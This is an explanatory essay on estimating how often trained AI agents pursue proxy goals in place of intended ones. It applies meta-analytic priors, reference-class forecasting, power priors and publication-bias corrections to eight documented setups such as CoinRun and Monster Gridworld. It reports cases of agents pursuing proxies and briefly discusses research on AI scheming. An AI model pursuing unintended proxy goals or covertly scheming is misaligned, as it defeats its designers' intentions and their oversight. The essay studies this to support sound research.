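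Röver, Bender and colleagues found in their examples that priors with different shapes but the same median gave similar results, and that the priors' scale mattered more than their shape. I am less sure that the half-Cauchy is harmless for proxy rates.

Röver, Bender and colleagues worked with treatment effects, whereas a proxy rate must lie between 0 and 100%. A very large τ pushes nearly every setup toward one end of that range or the other. If τ is 10, about two thirds of setups have rates below 1% or above 99%, and the half-Cauchy (1.0) prior puts 6% of its weight on values of τ above 10.

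### Priors learned from past meta-analyses

If an archive of past analyses exists, statisticians can use it to estimate how large τ tends to be. In *Summarizing empirical information on between-study heterogeneity for Bayesian random-effects meta-analysis*, Röver, Sturtz and colleagues (2022) did this with 40 meta-analyses from a German institute that assesses medical treatments. They gave each meta-analysis its own τ, assumed these values follow a half-normal distribution, and estimated the distribution's scale from all 131 studies together. For a future meta-analysis of the same kind, the model gives τ a median of 0.14 and a 95% chance of being below 0.46.

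Bartoš, Otte and colleagues used about 12,000 comparisons from the Cochrane archive, each with at least ten results, in *Empirical prior distributions for Bayesian meta-analyses* (2023). Their general prior for τ on the log odds ratio scale is an inverse-gamma distribution with shape 1.77 and scale 0.55, which has a median of about 0.38 and a 95% range from 0.11 to 3.1. It is wider than the German prior partly because they left out comparisons with an estimated τ below 0.01. They intend it for use alongside a second model in which τ is exactly zero.

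They also apply such a prior to two trials of honey for children's coughs, in which seven of 75 children who took honey became nervous, sleepless or hyperactive, compared with none of 79 who took nothing. With a prior for respiratory infections, the 95% range for τ was 0.10 to 3.13, and the data gave almost no evidence on whether the trials differed at all.

Goal misgeneralization has no such archive. Building one would take many groups of experiments, each with several setups and several agents per setup. Even then, the choice of archive would matter, since the German and Cochrane medians differ by a factor of almost three.

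### How often the intervals are right

A 95% interval should contain the true value in 95% of repetitions, and the percentage in which it actually does is its coverage. To calculate the standard interval for an average effect, analysts estimate the between-case spread, τ, treat that estimate as exact, and extend 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimated average. With few studies, the resulting interval is too narrow.

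The Hartung–Knapp method corrects it in two ways. It replaces 1.96 with a larger number from the t-distribution, which is 4.3 for three studies and 2.3 for ten. It also multiplies the variance of the average by

q = Σ wᵢ(yᵢ − μ̂)² / (k − 1)

where k is the number of studies, yᵢ is a study's result, μ̂ is the estimated average and wᵢ is one over the study's total variance. If the results happen to lie close together, q is tiny and the interval can end up narrower than the standard one. The modified version prevents this by never letting q fall below 1.

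A prediction interval gives a range for the effect in a new setting. The most common one, from Higgins and colleagues, adds the estimated τ² to the variance of the average and uses a t-distribution with k − 2 degrees of freedom, so it needs at least three studies. *Random effects meta‐analysis* tested all four intervals on 10,000 simulated meta-analyses per scenario. The table gives their coverage in per cent for studies of equal size. The spread is "large" if τ² is ten times the sampling variance of one study and "moderate" if the two are equal.

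| Interval | Large spread, 3 studies | 5 | 10 | Moderate spread, 3 studies | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, for the average | 82 | 88 | 92 | 90 | 91 | 93 |
| Hartung–Knapp, for the average | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| Modified Hartung–Knapp, for the average | 97 | 96 | 96 | 100 | 98 | 96 |
| Common prediction interval | 100 | 95 | 95 | 100 | 93 | 88 |

Hartung–Knapp does very well here, but its coverage with three studies fell to about 85% when the studies differed greatly in size. Collections of training setups will often be this uneven, because one team trains three agents and another trains a thousand. With three studies, the prediction interval almost always contains the true value because it is extremely wide. When the spread is moderate, its coverage falls as studies are added and, in the simulations, returns to 95% only with 100 studies.

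An interval with good coverage can also be too wide to be useful. With two studies, the Hartung–Knapp method multiplies the standard error by 12.7. In one example from Friede and colleagues, two trials each found a clear benefit, yet the method's interval for the combined odds ratio ran from about 0 to 129. When they simulated data resembling the three liver-transplant studies, the modified method's intervals contained the true value almost every time, but their average width was 5.6 in log odds ratios. The half-normal (1.0) prior gave 98% coverage with a width of 3.0, and the half-normal (0.5) prior gave 94% with a width of 2.4.

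The Bayesian intervals did well partly because the true τ in that simulation was 0.75, which both priors allow for. With two studies, the half-normal (0.5) prior gave reasonable coverage for τ up to 0.5, but coverage dropped considerably above that. An analyst who uses this prior for a population with τ of 2 will get intervals that are too narrow.

#### Newer prediction intervals

Two recent methods allow for error in the estimate of τ. In *Frequentist prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis via confidence-distribution propagation*, Noma and Schwarzer (2026) draw a value of τ² from a distribution that reflects how well different values fit the scatter among the studies, then an average effect given that value, and finally an effect for a new study. They repeat this 5,000 times and take the middle 95% of the new-study effects as the interval. In tests with four to 20 studies,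 the method's coverage generally matched or exceeded that of earlier methods, and its intervals were only modestly wider than the best of the earlier ones. With five studies, the commonly used intervals fell well short of their intended coverage.

Kronthaler and Held (2025), in *Prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis based on confidence distributions and Edgington's method*, use a similar method but let the interval be lopsided when the results are. Their interval usually reaches 95% coverage with more than three studies. A version that fixes τ at its estimate often covered less than 80% with three studies, and came close to 95% only with 50 studies and a large spread, because it ignores the uncertainty in that estimate. In their example of seven trials of steroids for COVID-19, the estimate of τ² was 0.03, with a confidence interval from 0.00 to 2.13, so τ could have been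 anything from 0 to about 1.5.

All of these methods, and the Bayesian analyses by Friede and colleagues, need a result and a standard error from each study. A setup with one agent has neither. The same is true of a setup in which every agent did the same thing, because its log-odds are infinite. Bartoš and colleagues found a group with no events in 23% of the Cochrane meta-analyses of yes-or-no outcomes, and they handle this by modelling the counts directly. The remaining option for the eight coded setups is a Bayesian model of counts with an explicit prior for τ.

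### What carries over to trained agents

The medical work shows that a handful of cases can't determine τ and that a plausible prior works better than a point estimate. The scales it recommends for that prior are harder to carry over. Each trial has its own control group, so having sicker patients at one hospital affects both groups and largely cancels out of the odds ratio. A proxy rate has no control group, so any difference between two setups can affect it.

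Röver, Bender and colleagues discuss a medical case with the same structure: predicting what share of patients with ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease, would recover on a placebo in a new trial. Because such rates probably vary more than treatment effects do, they doubled the scale of their usual prior, making it half-normal (1.0). The rates in the four earlier trials ranged from 6 to 15%, and the prediction interval for a new trial ran from 3 to 34%.

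Proxy rates may vary even more. CoinRun agents went from mostly missing the coin to mostly getting it after a small change in the training levels. If the proxy rate fell from 90% to 10%, for example, the difference would be 4.4 in log-odds. With τ at 0.5, fewer than one in a billion pairs of randomly chosen setups would differ by at least that much. The proportion would be about one in 500 with τ at 1, and one in eight with τ at 2.

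This supports a wider prior, but less strongly than it would if the two versions of CoinRun were a random pair, because Langosco and colleagues changed the feature they expected to matter. If the model includes that feature as a predictor, τ only has to account for the remaining differences. These may still be large, as they were between the ten language models that Mishra and colleagues trained on the same questions.

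Another reference point for τ, at the upper end, is 1.81, the standard deviation the log-odds would have if every rate from 0 to 100% were equally common. With a larger τ, rates cluster near 0 and 100%, so most setups produce nearly the same outcome on every run. The probability that τ exceeds 1.81 is 37% under the half-normal (2.0) prior and 7% under the half-normal (1.0) prior. Anyone who uses a very wide prior is therefore making a substantive claim about trained agents and should be ready to defend it.

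The half-normal (1.0) prior is a sensible starting point when the setups either all included separating situations in training or all lacked them. The half-normal (2.0) prior is easier to defend for a population that mixes the two kinds, as the eight setups do. The half-normal (0.5) prior, the medical default, seems too narrow for either.

### Choosing and reporting the prior

The scale is easiest to choose by thinking about rates.

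1. Before looking at the outcomes, write down a range that should contain the rates of 95% of setups. Convert both ends to log-odds and divide the distance between them by 4.4 to get the scale of the half-normal prior. A range of 20 to 95% gives a scale of 1.0.
2. Check the answer against the number of agents that other setups could be worth. Anyone who would trust ten agents from the new setup over any amount of evidence from elsewhere believes that τ is at least 0.7 or so.
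3. Fit the model to the counts of agents in each setup, and compare the posterior for τ with its prior. If they look the same, the data had nothing to add.
4. Report the prediction interval for a new setup's rate next to the credible interval for the average rate.
5. Halve and double the scale, and report those results too. Röver, Bender and colleagues warn that running many alternative priors breeds ambiguity, so the three scales should be fixed in advance.

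For the eight setups, with a uniform prior on the average rate, the results are approximately as follows.

| Prior for τ | Probability of a proxy in one run | 95% interval for the average rate | 95% interval for a new setup's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-normal (0.5) | 70% | 40 to 93% | 33 to 95% |
| Half-normal (1.0) | 70% | 40 to 93% | 20 to 98% |
| Half-normal (2.0) | 70% | 40 to 93% | 5% to over 99% |

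Only the last column changes, entirely because of the prior. If an evaluator doesn't know whether the new agent's training included separating situations, the bottom row applies, and almost any rate remains possible for that setup. Training a second and third agent in each of the eight setups would bring the rows' values closer together.

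## Weighting cases by their resemblance to the agent in question

So far, every setup in the case table has counted equally. But the evaluator usually knows a good deal about the new agent, such as what kind of system it is, how its developers trained it and which proxy it seems most likely to pursue. Someone assessing a maze agent can presumably learn more from the Maze experiment than from a language model doing arithmetic. It is hard to use this knowledge without picking the cases that lead to a preferred answer.

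### Forecasting from a reference class

The psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, argued that people rely too heavily on the details of the case in front of them and neglect how similar cases turned out. That is why writers and engineers keep underestimating how long their projects will take, even when they remember earlier delays. Kahneman and Tversky proposed a procedure with five steps:

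1. Choose a reference class, the group of past cases that will supply the base rate.
2. Estimate how outcomes vary within it.
3. Make an intuitive estimate from the details of the case.
4. Judge how well such details predict outcomes.
5. Move the intuitive estimate towards the class average, and move it further if the details predict poorly.

In their example, a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, while books of its kind average 4,000. 80% of the time, the publisher could tell which of two manuscripts will sell better. On a scale where guessing (50%) scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 1, this is a score of 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. The corrected forecast is therefore 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies.

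Suppose an evaluator reads about a new agent's training and estimates a 10% chance that it will pursue a proxy for its intended goal, while the class of eight setups gives 70%. If the evaluator correctly picks, 60% of the time, which of two setups is more likely to produce a proxy, the score is 0.2. The corrected estimate is then 58%, a fifth of the way from 70% to 10%. This is only a rough guide, because the formula was designed for quantities such as sales. The 60% is also a guess, since evaluators have no track record of such predictions to measure it from.

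Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned the idea into a procedure for governments. The UK Department for Transport hired him and the consultancy Cowi to measure how far past projects had exceeded their budgets (Flyvbjerg, 2006, *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*). From 172 completed road projects, they calculated that a planner who accepts a 50% risk of overspending should add 15% to the estimated cost, and one who accepts a 20% risk should add 32%. For rail projects, the corresponding additions are 40% and 57%.

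Planners first used these figures in 2004, on a proposed tram line in Edinburgh. Its promoters estimated the cost at about £320 million, including a 25% allowance for surprises. Reviewers applied the rail figures to the base cost and got £357 million for a 50% risk of going over budget and £400 million for a 20% risk. The tram that opened in 2014 cost about £628 million in 2004 prices. The comparison is inexact because the city had changed the route, but even the estimates based on a large reference class were far below the final cost.

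A smaller class is harder to check. Flyvbjerg, Hon and Fok (2016), in *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects*, collected 25 projects and compared them with 863 from elsewhere. To validate the method, they left out each of 18 projects in turn and checked whether an allowance based on the other 17 would have covered its overrun. The allowance for a 50% risk was enough in nine cases, and the one for a 20% risk in 14. The first result was inevitable, because exactly nine of any 18 different numbers are below the median of the other 17. The check therefore can't show whether the class suits the next project.

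### Evidence that base rates help

The best evidence comes from a forecasting tournament that US intelligence agencies sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, randomly assigned volunteers to a training course or a control group, then had them forecast events such as whether Russia would test a missile by a certain date. The course took less than an hour and covered base rates, among other topics. It improved accuracy by 6 to 11% on the Brier score, which is based on the squared gap between forecasts and outcomes.

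In the final year of the Good Judgment Project, trained forecasters could tag each explanation of a forecast with the principles they had used. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, forecasts tagged "comparison classes" had an average Brier score of 0.17, compared with 0.26 for the next-best tag (lower is better). The forecasters chose their own tags, so they may have used comparison classes mainly on easy questions. But when Chang and colleagues adjusted for the difficulty of each question, using comparison classes was still the only one of the ten principles significantly linked to better accuracy.

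This is good evidence for looking up base rates when forecasting politics a few months ahead. But the forecasters could often find many precedents and later learned whether they were right, so it isn't evidence that a base rate from eight dissimilar experiments would help.

### What eight agents can't provide

Flyvbjerg writes that a reference class must be broad enough for statistics and narrow enough for a fair comparison. A planner with 172 roads can leave out the bridges and bicycle paths and still have plenty of cases, but leaving the less relevant agents out of the case table soon reduces it to two or three. Kahneman and Tversky warn that estimates of extreme outcomes are unreliable when data are sparse.

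The UK team used statistical tests to check that the projects in each category had similar risks, but eight yes-or-no outcomes are too few for such a test. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) describes choosing a reference class as "both art and science" and calls obtaining valid data the hardest part. Road projects leave financial records whether or not they go over budget, whereas most of the eight setups were documented because the agent failed.

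One of Kahneman and Tversky's suggestions does apply here, which is to compare dissimilar cases by a measure they share. Development projects in different technologies are easier to compare by percentage overrun than by cost. Similarly, rewards in CoinRun and Monster Gridworld have nothing in common, but an evaluator can place both agents on the scale described earlier, from the intended goal to the proxy.

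### Several classes for one agent

The reference class problem is that any case belongs to many classes, which can have different base rates. John Venn described it in 1876, using the example of a 50-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis, whose estimated chance of reaching 61 depends on whether one looks up Englishmen, 50-year-olds or tuberculosis patients.

Suppose an agent learned a new game by reinforcement learning, with the target always in the same place during training. The table applies Laplace's rule to five classes the agent could belong to.

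| Class | Proxy cases | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| All eight setups | 6 of 8 | 70% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 5 of 7 | 67% |
| The proxy is a place | 2 of 3 | 60% |
| Few or no separating situations in training | 6 of 6 | 88% |
| All three of these features | 2 of 2 | 75% |

The narrowest class is the most relevant, but its estimate is based on two real cases and two imaginary ones. No formula can determine which row is right. A cautious evaluator can report every row, which gives a range of 60 to 88%.

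If a decision requires a single number, the evaluator can take a weighted average of the classes and state the weights so that readers can substitute their own. Suppose the class with few or no separating situations gets half the weight, because there is a good theoretical reason to think those situations matter, and the class of all eight setups and the class where the proxy is a place get a quarter each. The average is then 76%. Averaging adds no evidence, though, because the fixed-coin version of CoinRun is in all three classes.

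### Counting a case as a fraction

Choosing a class gives each case a weight of either 1 or 0. A power prior allows weights in between. As Ye, Han and colleagues, in *Normalized Power Prior Bayesian Analysis*, explain, it raises the likelihood of the past data to a fractional power, which sets how heavily the analyst discounts them. For yes-or-no outcomes, this means that each case counts as a fraction of a case. If case i has weight aᵢ, and yᵢ is 1 for a proxy case and 0 for an intended one, Laplace's rule becomes

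P(next case is a proxy case) = (1 + Σ aᵢyᵢ) / (2 + Σ aᵢ)

*The power prior* (Ibrahim, Chen and colleagues, 2015) reports that statisticians use power priors in fields from genetics to engineering. Clinical trials often use them to supplement a small control group with patients from earlier trials. Lesaffre (2023) cites a review in which eight of 58 papers simply pooled the old data with the new, and considers this too naive in general. In one series of Dutch blood-cancer trials, the control treatments were basically the same, but the standard of care changed over the years.

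At half weight, the eight setups count as four cases, three of them proxy cases. The estimate is then 4/6, or 67%, and the 95% credible interval widens from 40–93% to 28–95%. The table shows the results for other weights and for a starting probability of a proxy of 20% instead of 50%, still with two imaginary cases in total.

| Weight of each case | Effective count | Estimate, starting from 50% | 95% credible interval | Estimate, starting from 20% |
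|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 of 8 | 70% | 40 to 93% | 64% |
| ½ | 3 of 4 | 67% | 28 to 95% | 57% |
| ¼ | 1.5 of 2 | 63% | 18 to 96% | 48% |
| 0 | None | 50% | 3 to 98% | 20% |

Discounting the cases moves the estimate towards the starting point, so it is not a neutral form of caution. An analyst who discounts heavily needs to defend that starting point, as with Davidson's generalized rule.

The weights can also differ between cases. For the new game agent, an evaluator might give full weight to the fixed versions of CoinRun and Maze, half weight to the other CoinRun setup, Keys and Chests and both versions of Monster Gridworld, and a quarter weight to Cultural Transmission and Evaluating Expressions. The weights total 4.5, of which 3.5 comes from cases where the agent pursued a proxy. The estimated chance that the new agent will pursue a proxy is then 69%, with an interval of 32 to 95%.

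Weighting the cases moved the estimate by only one point, because the discounts reduced the weights of proxy and intended cases about equally. The weights of the two intended cases matter far more. If the evaluator dropped both because their training included separating situations and the new agent's did not, the estimate would rise to 82%. It is therefore best to have someone who hasn't seen the outcomes choose the weights, or at least to fix them before calculating anything.

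#### Weights from a hierarchical model

Chen and Ibrahim (2006), in *The relationship between the power prior and hierarchical models*, justified the power prior by deriving formal links between the two methods. A simple version with one past setup shows how the between-case spread τ can determine a weight. Suppose the past setup's log-odds have a standard error of s. As evidence about a new setup, that result has a variance of s² + 2τ², because each of the two setups can differ from the population average. The right weight for the past data is therefore

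a = s² / (s² + 2τ²)

With a proxy rate of 70% and τ set to 1, ten agents from the past setup get a weight of 0.19 each, so together they count as about two agents from the new setup. A thousand agents from the past setup count as only 2.4. This weighting keeps a single large study, such as the thousand maze agents of Ramanauskas and Şimşek, from dominating the estimate.

The reason to discount the eight setups in the case table would be that the new agent may come from a population with a different average. The formula gives no reason to discount them, because τ doesn't affect the 70% estimate for a single run.

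### Letting new results decide

A fixed weight stays the same even if the new agents behave nothing like the old ones. *A review of dynamic borrowing methods with applications in pharmaceutical research* (Lesaffre, Qi and colleagues, 2024) names the power prior and the meta-analytic-predictive prior as the two main ways to use historical data. The second is a hierarchical model's prediction for a new study, like the ranges given earlier for a new setup's rate.

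A robust mixture prior adds a safeguard to such a prediction. It combines an informative prior, based on the past cases, with a vague one that ignores them:

prior = w × informative prior + (1 − w) × vague prior

Here w is the probability that the past cases are relevant. Once results from the new setup arrive, Bayes' rule raises w if the informative prior predicted them better and lowers it if the vague prior did.

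In a simple example, the informative prior is Beta(7, 3), which Laplace's rule gives for six in eight, and the vague prior is uniform. This assumes that if the old setups are relevant, the new setup shares their average rate. For w = 1/2, the table shows the probability that the next agent from the new setup pursues a proxy.

| Results from the new setup | Full weight | Half weight | Robust mixture |
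|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 70% | 67% | 60% |
| Three agents, all proxy | 77% | 78% | 78% |
| Three agents, all intended | 54% | 44% | 25% |

After three agents that pursue the intended goal, the full-weight method still puts the probability of a proxy goal above 50%. The mixture's estimate drops to 25%, because w has fallen from 50% to 15%. If all three agents pursue a proxy instead, w rises to 60% and all three methods give nearly the same estimate.

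The mixture is most useful to an evaluator who plans to train a few agents in the new setup. Without results from them, w stays at the value the evaluator chose. The same is true of power priors that learn the weight from data.

### Evolution, human learning and trained networks

People who forecast the goals of future AI systems sometimes use cases that resemble the agent much less than CoinRun does. A common argument, which the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has made, uses human evolution. Natural selection favoured genes that spread, yet humans don't pursue the spread of their genes as a goal. Likewise, training an AI system on an objective may not produce a system that pursues it.

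Quintin Pope, an AI alignment researcher, objects that human learning is a better reference class. In that class, the brain's reward circuitry takes the place of the training objective, and a person's values take the place of the learned goal. Pope gives five reasons:

- Training adjusts an AI system's thinking directly, as learning does in a person. Evolution adjusts genes, which specify a brain that then has to learn. The genome also has far fewer adjustable parameters than a brain or a large neural network.
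- There are billions of people, each with a somewhat different brain and upbringing, but humans evolved only once.
- Human lives sample a wider range of learning processes than one evolutionary history does, although both cover a tiny part of what is possible.
- Researchers can observe human learning today and run experiments on it, while the selection pressures on early humans are mostly guesswork.
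- Evolution could not have succeeded anyway. No early human had the concept of genetic fitness, so selection had no chance to favour people who valued it.

Pope also argues that once we know a person's learning process, reward circuitry and environment, we can learn nothing more about their values from their evolutionary history.

The resulting weights are about 60% for human learning, 4% for evolution and 36% for everything else, including economics, microbial ecology and machine-learning experiments. Pope said he had not considered them very deeply. In a later note, he said he had learned more about inductive biases and deep learning theory and had shifted the weights "quite a lot" towards current machine-learning results, but he gave no new figures.

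These weights are shares of a total, like the weights used to average several classes. If evolution has a 4% share, treating it as a certain failure adds at most four percentage points to the estimated chance of failure. If human learning has a 60% share, changing the verdict on it from 20% to 70% adds 30 points.

That verdict is debatable, because Pope acknowledges that people are not aligned with their own reward circuitry. Most would refuse to press a button that gave them endless pleasure but killed a family member, because they would act on values they had already learned. If the "intended goal" is maximum reward, human learning is a proxy case, and so is evolution. Shifting weight from evolution to human learning then doesn't affect the probability of a proxy, but it does change the kind to expect, since people's values usually have a lot in common with what they have found rewarding.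 Neither example would qualify for the case table, because nobody stated an intended goal in advance.

#### Billions of humans are not billions of cases

The argument from numbers is the weakest of the five. People have nearly all the same genes, the same basic brain structure and much the same reward circuitry. In the case table's terms, they are more like many runs of one setup than many different setups.

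Because of the design effect, a very large number of people whose outcomes have a correlation of ρ provide only about as much information about learning systems in general as 1/ρ independent cases. Eight billion people count as about two cases if the correlation is 0.5, and about ten if it is 0.1. A forecaster who counted each person separately would become nearly certain about AI systems from the equivalent of a handful of independent observations.

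The number of human cases does matter for other questions. Billions of different childhoods provide a lot of evidence about how upbringing affects values in a human brain, but they can't show what would happen with a different kind of brain. The case for preferring human learning to evolution therefore has to rest on Pope's other reasons, the most important of which is probably the similarity between human learning and AI training.

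### Predicting goals from training history

Experiments on trained networks avoid much of this argument about analogies. In the largest relevant one, Brown and Young tried to use a description of an agent's training to predict what the agent would pursue.

The 298 agents trained in small mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Of these, 108 trained without distractors, which are extra objects that earn no reward. Twelve of the 108 had a single goal, and the other 96 learned one goal and then went through a second stage of training, in some cases with the same object. The remaining 190 agents trained in other ways, most of them with distractors.

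The tests put two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. With 24 possible objects, including a colour and two shapes that had never been goals, there were 276 pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with every pair.

The agents mostly made consistent choices between unfamiliar objects, although nothing in training required this. Brown and Young used three quarters of each agent's choices to score the objects for that agent, much as chess ratings score players. Excluding near-ties, the scores predicted which object the agent would prefer in the remaining pairs with 89.7% accuracy. This shows that the preferences are coherent, but not that they can be forecast from training, since the scores come from testing the same agent on other pairs.

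#### Early goals persist

Preferences from the first stage of training often survived the second. One agent that first learned to seek a blue object still strongly preferred blue after further training to seek a cross. Across all the two-stage agents without distractors, features that appeared only in the first goal ended up with much more value than they would have had if they had been in neither goal.

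If the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature, and the agent learned less about the new one. For example, an agent that already sought red things could succeed at finding a red cross without developing much of a preference for crosses. Reversing the order of the goals could then change the agent's final preferences considerably.

#### A model of how preferences form

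Brown and Young explain these patterns with a model they call latent policy gradients. It represents an agent's preferences with ten numbers in place of the network's 4.8 million parameters. An object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape, and the agent is more likely to choose an object with a higher value. Training on a goal raises that goal's value to a fixed target. Features the network picks up easily, such as the cross shape, get more of the increase.

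In a simplified example, all features are equally easy to learn, their values start at 0, and training raises the sum of a goal's feature values to 2. Training on a red cross raises "red" and "cross" to 1 each. If the next goal is a red ring, its total is already 1, so training adds only 0.5 each to "red" and "ring". The agent ends up with 1.5 for "red", 1 for "cross" and 0.5 for "ring", so it prefers crosses to rings even though its latest goal was a ring. If it had trained only on the red ring, "ring" would have reached 1.

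The full model has 57 fitted parameters, which are the same for all 298 agents. It predicted the preferred object from training history alone in 87.7% of pairs when the data included episodes in which the agent reached neither object, and in 79.0% when the data excluded them. These figures are for the agents used to fit the model, but its prediction error was only slightly larger for training histories left out of the fit. A version fitted only to agents with one stage of training also predicted two-stage agents much better than chance.

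Including the earlier goal mattered more than the order of the goals. Accuracy fell from 87.7% to 77.3% in a version that used only the last goal, but only to 87.1% in one that used both goals and ignored their order.

All the agents used one network design and one training algorithm in one kind of maze, with a single random seed for each agent. The model also treats an object's value as a simple sum, which may not hold for more complicated goals. It predicts preferences between objects, not whether an agent will pursue the intended goal. As with the yellow line and the gem, someone still has to decide whether the designers cared about colour or shape.

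### When to replace the base rate

Brown and Young's model is clearly better than a base rate for a new agent in one of these mazes, because it uses that agent's own history and can predict which proxy the agent will prefer. For a language model trained in several stages, their model gives a good reason to look at the early stages, but no usable probability.

A prediction from training features should replace the base rate if it meets four conditions:

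1. It comes from many setups in which the relevant features varied.
2. It has predicted the outcomes of setups that played no part in fitting it, and did so better than the base rate.
3. The new agent's training resembles those setups, at least in the features that the model uses.
4. The model predicts the same outcome that the evaluator cares about.

If a prediction meets only some of these conditions, the evaluator can adjust it towards the base rate, as in Kahneman and Tversky's fifth step. A track record on left-out setups would let the evaluator measure how much to adjust instead of guessing.

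A regression on the eight setups fails the first two conditions. A logistic regression predicts the log-odds of a proxy from features of the training, and here its only feature might be whether training contained a useful number of separating situations. All six setups without them are proxy cases, and both setups with them are intended cases. The best estimate of the feature's effect is therefore infinite, as it is for setups whose runs all agree, and any prior that makes it finite largely determines the answer.

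Other features could fit just as well by accident. If a yes-or-no feature is unrelated to the outcome and equally likely to be present or absent in each setup, it has a 1 in 128 chance of perfectly separating the six proxy cases from the two intended ones. An analyst who tries 50 such features has about a 32% chance of finding at least one that does. A perfect fit is even more likely when a regression combines several features, and seven suitable ones can reproduce any eight outcomes.

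The evidence for using separating situations as a feature therefore comes mostly from the proof and experiments of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, not from the table. An analyst can reasonably choose this one feature in advance and make separate estimates for cases with and without separating situations, with wide intervals. To learn which other features matter, researchers would need to vary them across many more setups, as Brown and Young did with colour, shape and the order of goals.

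## Correcting for which cases get published and how they are labelled

Weighting cases by their resemblance to a new agent can't correct for cases that nobody documented. The 2022 papers were written to demonstrate goal misgeneralization, and other researchers have little reason to document agents that behave as intended.

Intended behaviour does get published when researchers can attribute it to a remedy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues interpret high reward on separating levels as a sign that training prevented goal misgeneralization, and both intended cases in the case table are of this kind. Hardly any documented cases involve an agent that could have learned a plausible proxy but pursued the intended goal without a remedy.

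In at least one area of machine learning, article abstracts rarely report negative results. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, sampled articles on using machine learning to solve partial differential equations, such as those that describe fluids. Of the 232 abstracts that mentioned experimental results, 220 reported only positive results, 12 reported both positive and negative results, and none reported only negative results.

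*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) makes a related complaint about research on whether AI systems scheme, meaning that they covertly pursue goals nobody intended. Much of the evidence consists of striking examples, often without a baseline. The paper compares this research with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language, when researchers noted down the most impressive signs. Excitement about those attempts collapsed after the psychologist Herb Terrace documented every interaction between a chimpanzee and its trainers and counted the chimpanzee's signs.

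### How much coaxing the examples took

After the DeepMind paper came out, its authors answered a question about how hard the examples had been to find and how much coaxing they took. Cultural Transmission and InstructGPT, the two they had found "in the wild", took none. The designed examples varied, according to an account given from memory:

- Evaluating Expressions worked immediately. The idea was that a model whose task always requires gathering information might learn to gather it for its own sake.
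- Monster Gridworld took quite a bit of adjustment, although the team knew from the beginning which failure it wanted. Some early agents ran away from the monsters instead of picking up shields, so the team made the monsters faster. Others never learned to plan a path.
- Tree Gridworld was originally a version of Monster Gridworld in which the agent never stops learning. The team couldn't find a training algorithm that worked, removed the shields, and then got the failure fairly quickly.

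The team also tried "lots of other things" that weren't good enough to publish. One was a language model that summarised news articles. The team suspected that it might learn the goal of stating facts, and then invent some when summarising essays that contained none. It sometimes did, but it behaved too strangely for anyone to say that it was competently pursuing the wrong goal.

These remarks support a correction, though perhaps a smaller one than they first suggest. Most of the discarded attempts that the team described broke down or never learned the task, and an incompetent agent doesn't belong in the count under either code. The version with slow monsters, which never became a case, is more troubling. Its agents could run away, so they had less reason to value shields and might have gone straight for the apples once the monsters were gone.

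One reader concluded that this kind of failure isn't the default in most situations. The researchers agreed about the systems of 2022, but not about future systems that are more general and competent.

### The selection ratio

Let t be the true share of proxy cases among all setups that would qualify for the case table, whether or not anyone documented them. The selection ratio, r, is how many times likelier researchers are to document a proxy case than an intended one. If they document an intended case with probability c, they document a proxy case with probability rc. Documented proxy cases then make up rct of all qualifying setups, and documented intended cases make up c(1 − t). The share of proxy cases in the record is

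q = rt / (rt + 1 − t)

Since c cancels, only the ratio matters. Andrews and Kasy (2017), in *Identification of and correction for publication bias*, make the same point about journals: multiplying every publication probability by a constant doesn't change the distribution of published results. Solving for t gives the correction:

t = q / (q + r(1 − q))

In terms of odds, the correction simply divides the odds of a proxy by r.

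Suppose 12 setups qualify and half of them are proxy cases. If researchers write up all six proxy cases but only two of the six intended ones, r is 3 and six of the eight documented cases are proxy cases. To correct for this, each documented intended case counts three times, so the corrected share of proxy cases is 6 / (6 + 3 × 2), or 50%. *Assessing robustness to worst case publication bias using a simple subset meta-analysis* (Mathur, 2024) describes the same correction as a form of weighting, like the weighting pollsters use when their sample isn't representative.

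The table applies the correction to the raw share of 75% and to both ends of the 40–93% interval from Laplace's rule.

| r | True share if 75% of documented cases are proxy cases | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 40 to 93% |
| 2 | 60% | 25 to 86% |
| 3 | 50% | 18 to 80% |
| 10 | 23% | 6 to 55% |
| 30 | 9% | 2 to 29% |

For the next agent, the right estimate is the average of t over the posterior, which is 47% at r = 3 and 23% at r = 10, compared with 70% without selection. These figures use Laplace's uniform prior on the documented share. Putting the uniform prior on the true share instead gives 52% at r = 3, so the choice of prior matters, but much less than r does.

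The correction works only if the record includes some intended cases. If the record contains only the six headline arms, q and t are both 100%, whatever the value of r.

Using one r for all eight setups is also a simplification. The main arm of a demonstration has to show an agent pursuing a proxy, so its r is close to infinite. Researchers who test a remedy want to report the arms in which it worked, which pushes r towards 1 or below.

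### Finding a value for r

We can't estimate r from the eight cases. A true share of 75% without selection, 50% with r = 3 and 23% with r = 10 would all lead us to expect the same record. Even eight thousand cases wouldn't let us tell these possibilities apart if we had only a code for each, so the value of r has to come from other information.

Researchers in other fields have measured this selection. *Estimating publication bias in meta-analyses of peer-reviewed studies* (Mathur and VanderWeele, 2019) examined 63 meta-analyses of at least 40 studies each and estimated that significant results in the expected direction were 1.2 times as likely to be published as other results. The figure for developmental psychology was 4.7, but *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) notes that it comes from only five meta-analyses. Andrews and Kasy estimated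 that studies finding that minimum wages reduce employment were about 3 times as likely to be published. They estimated a ratio of over 30 from replications in experimental economics and psychology.

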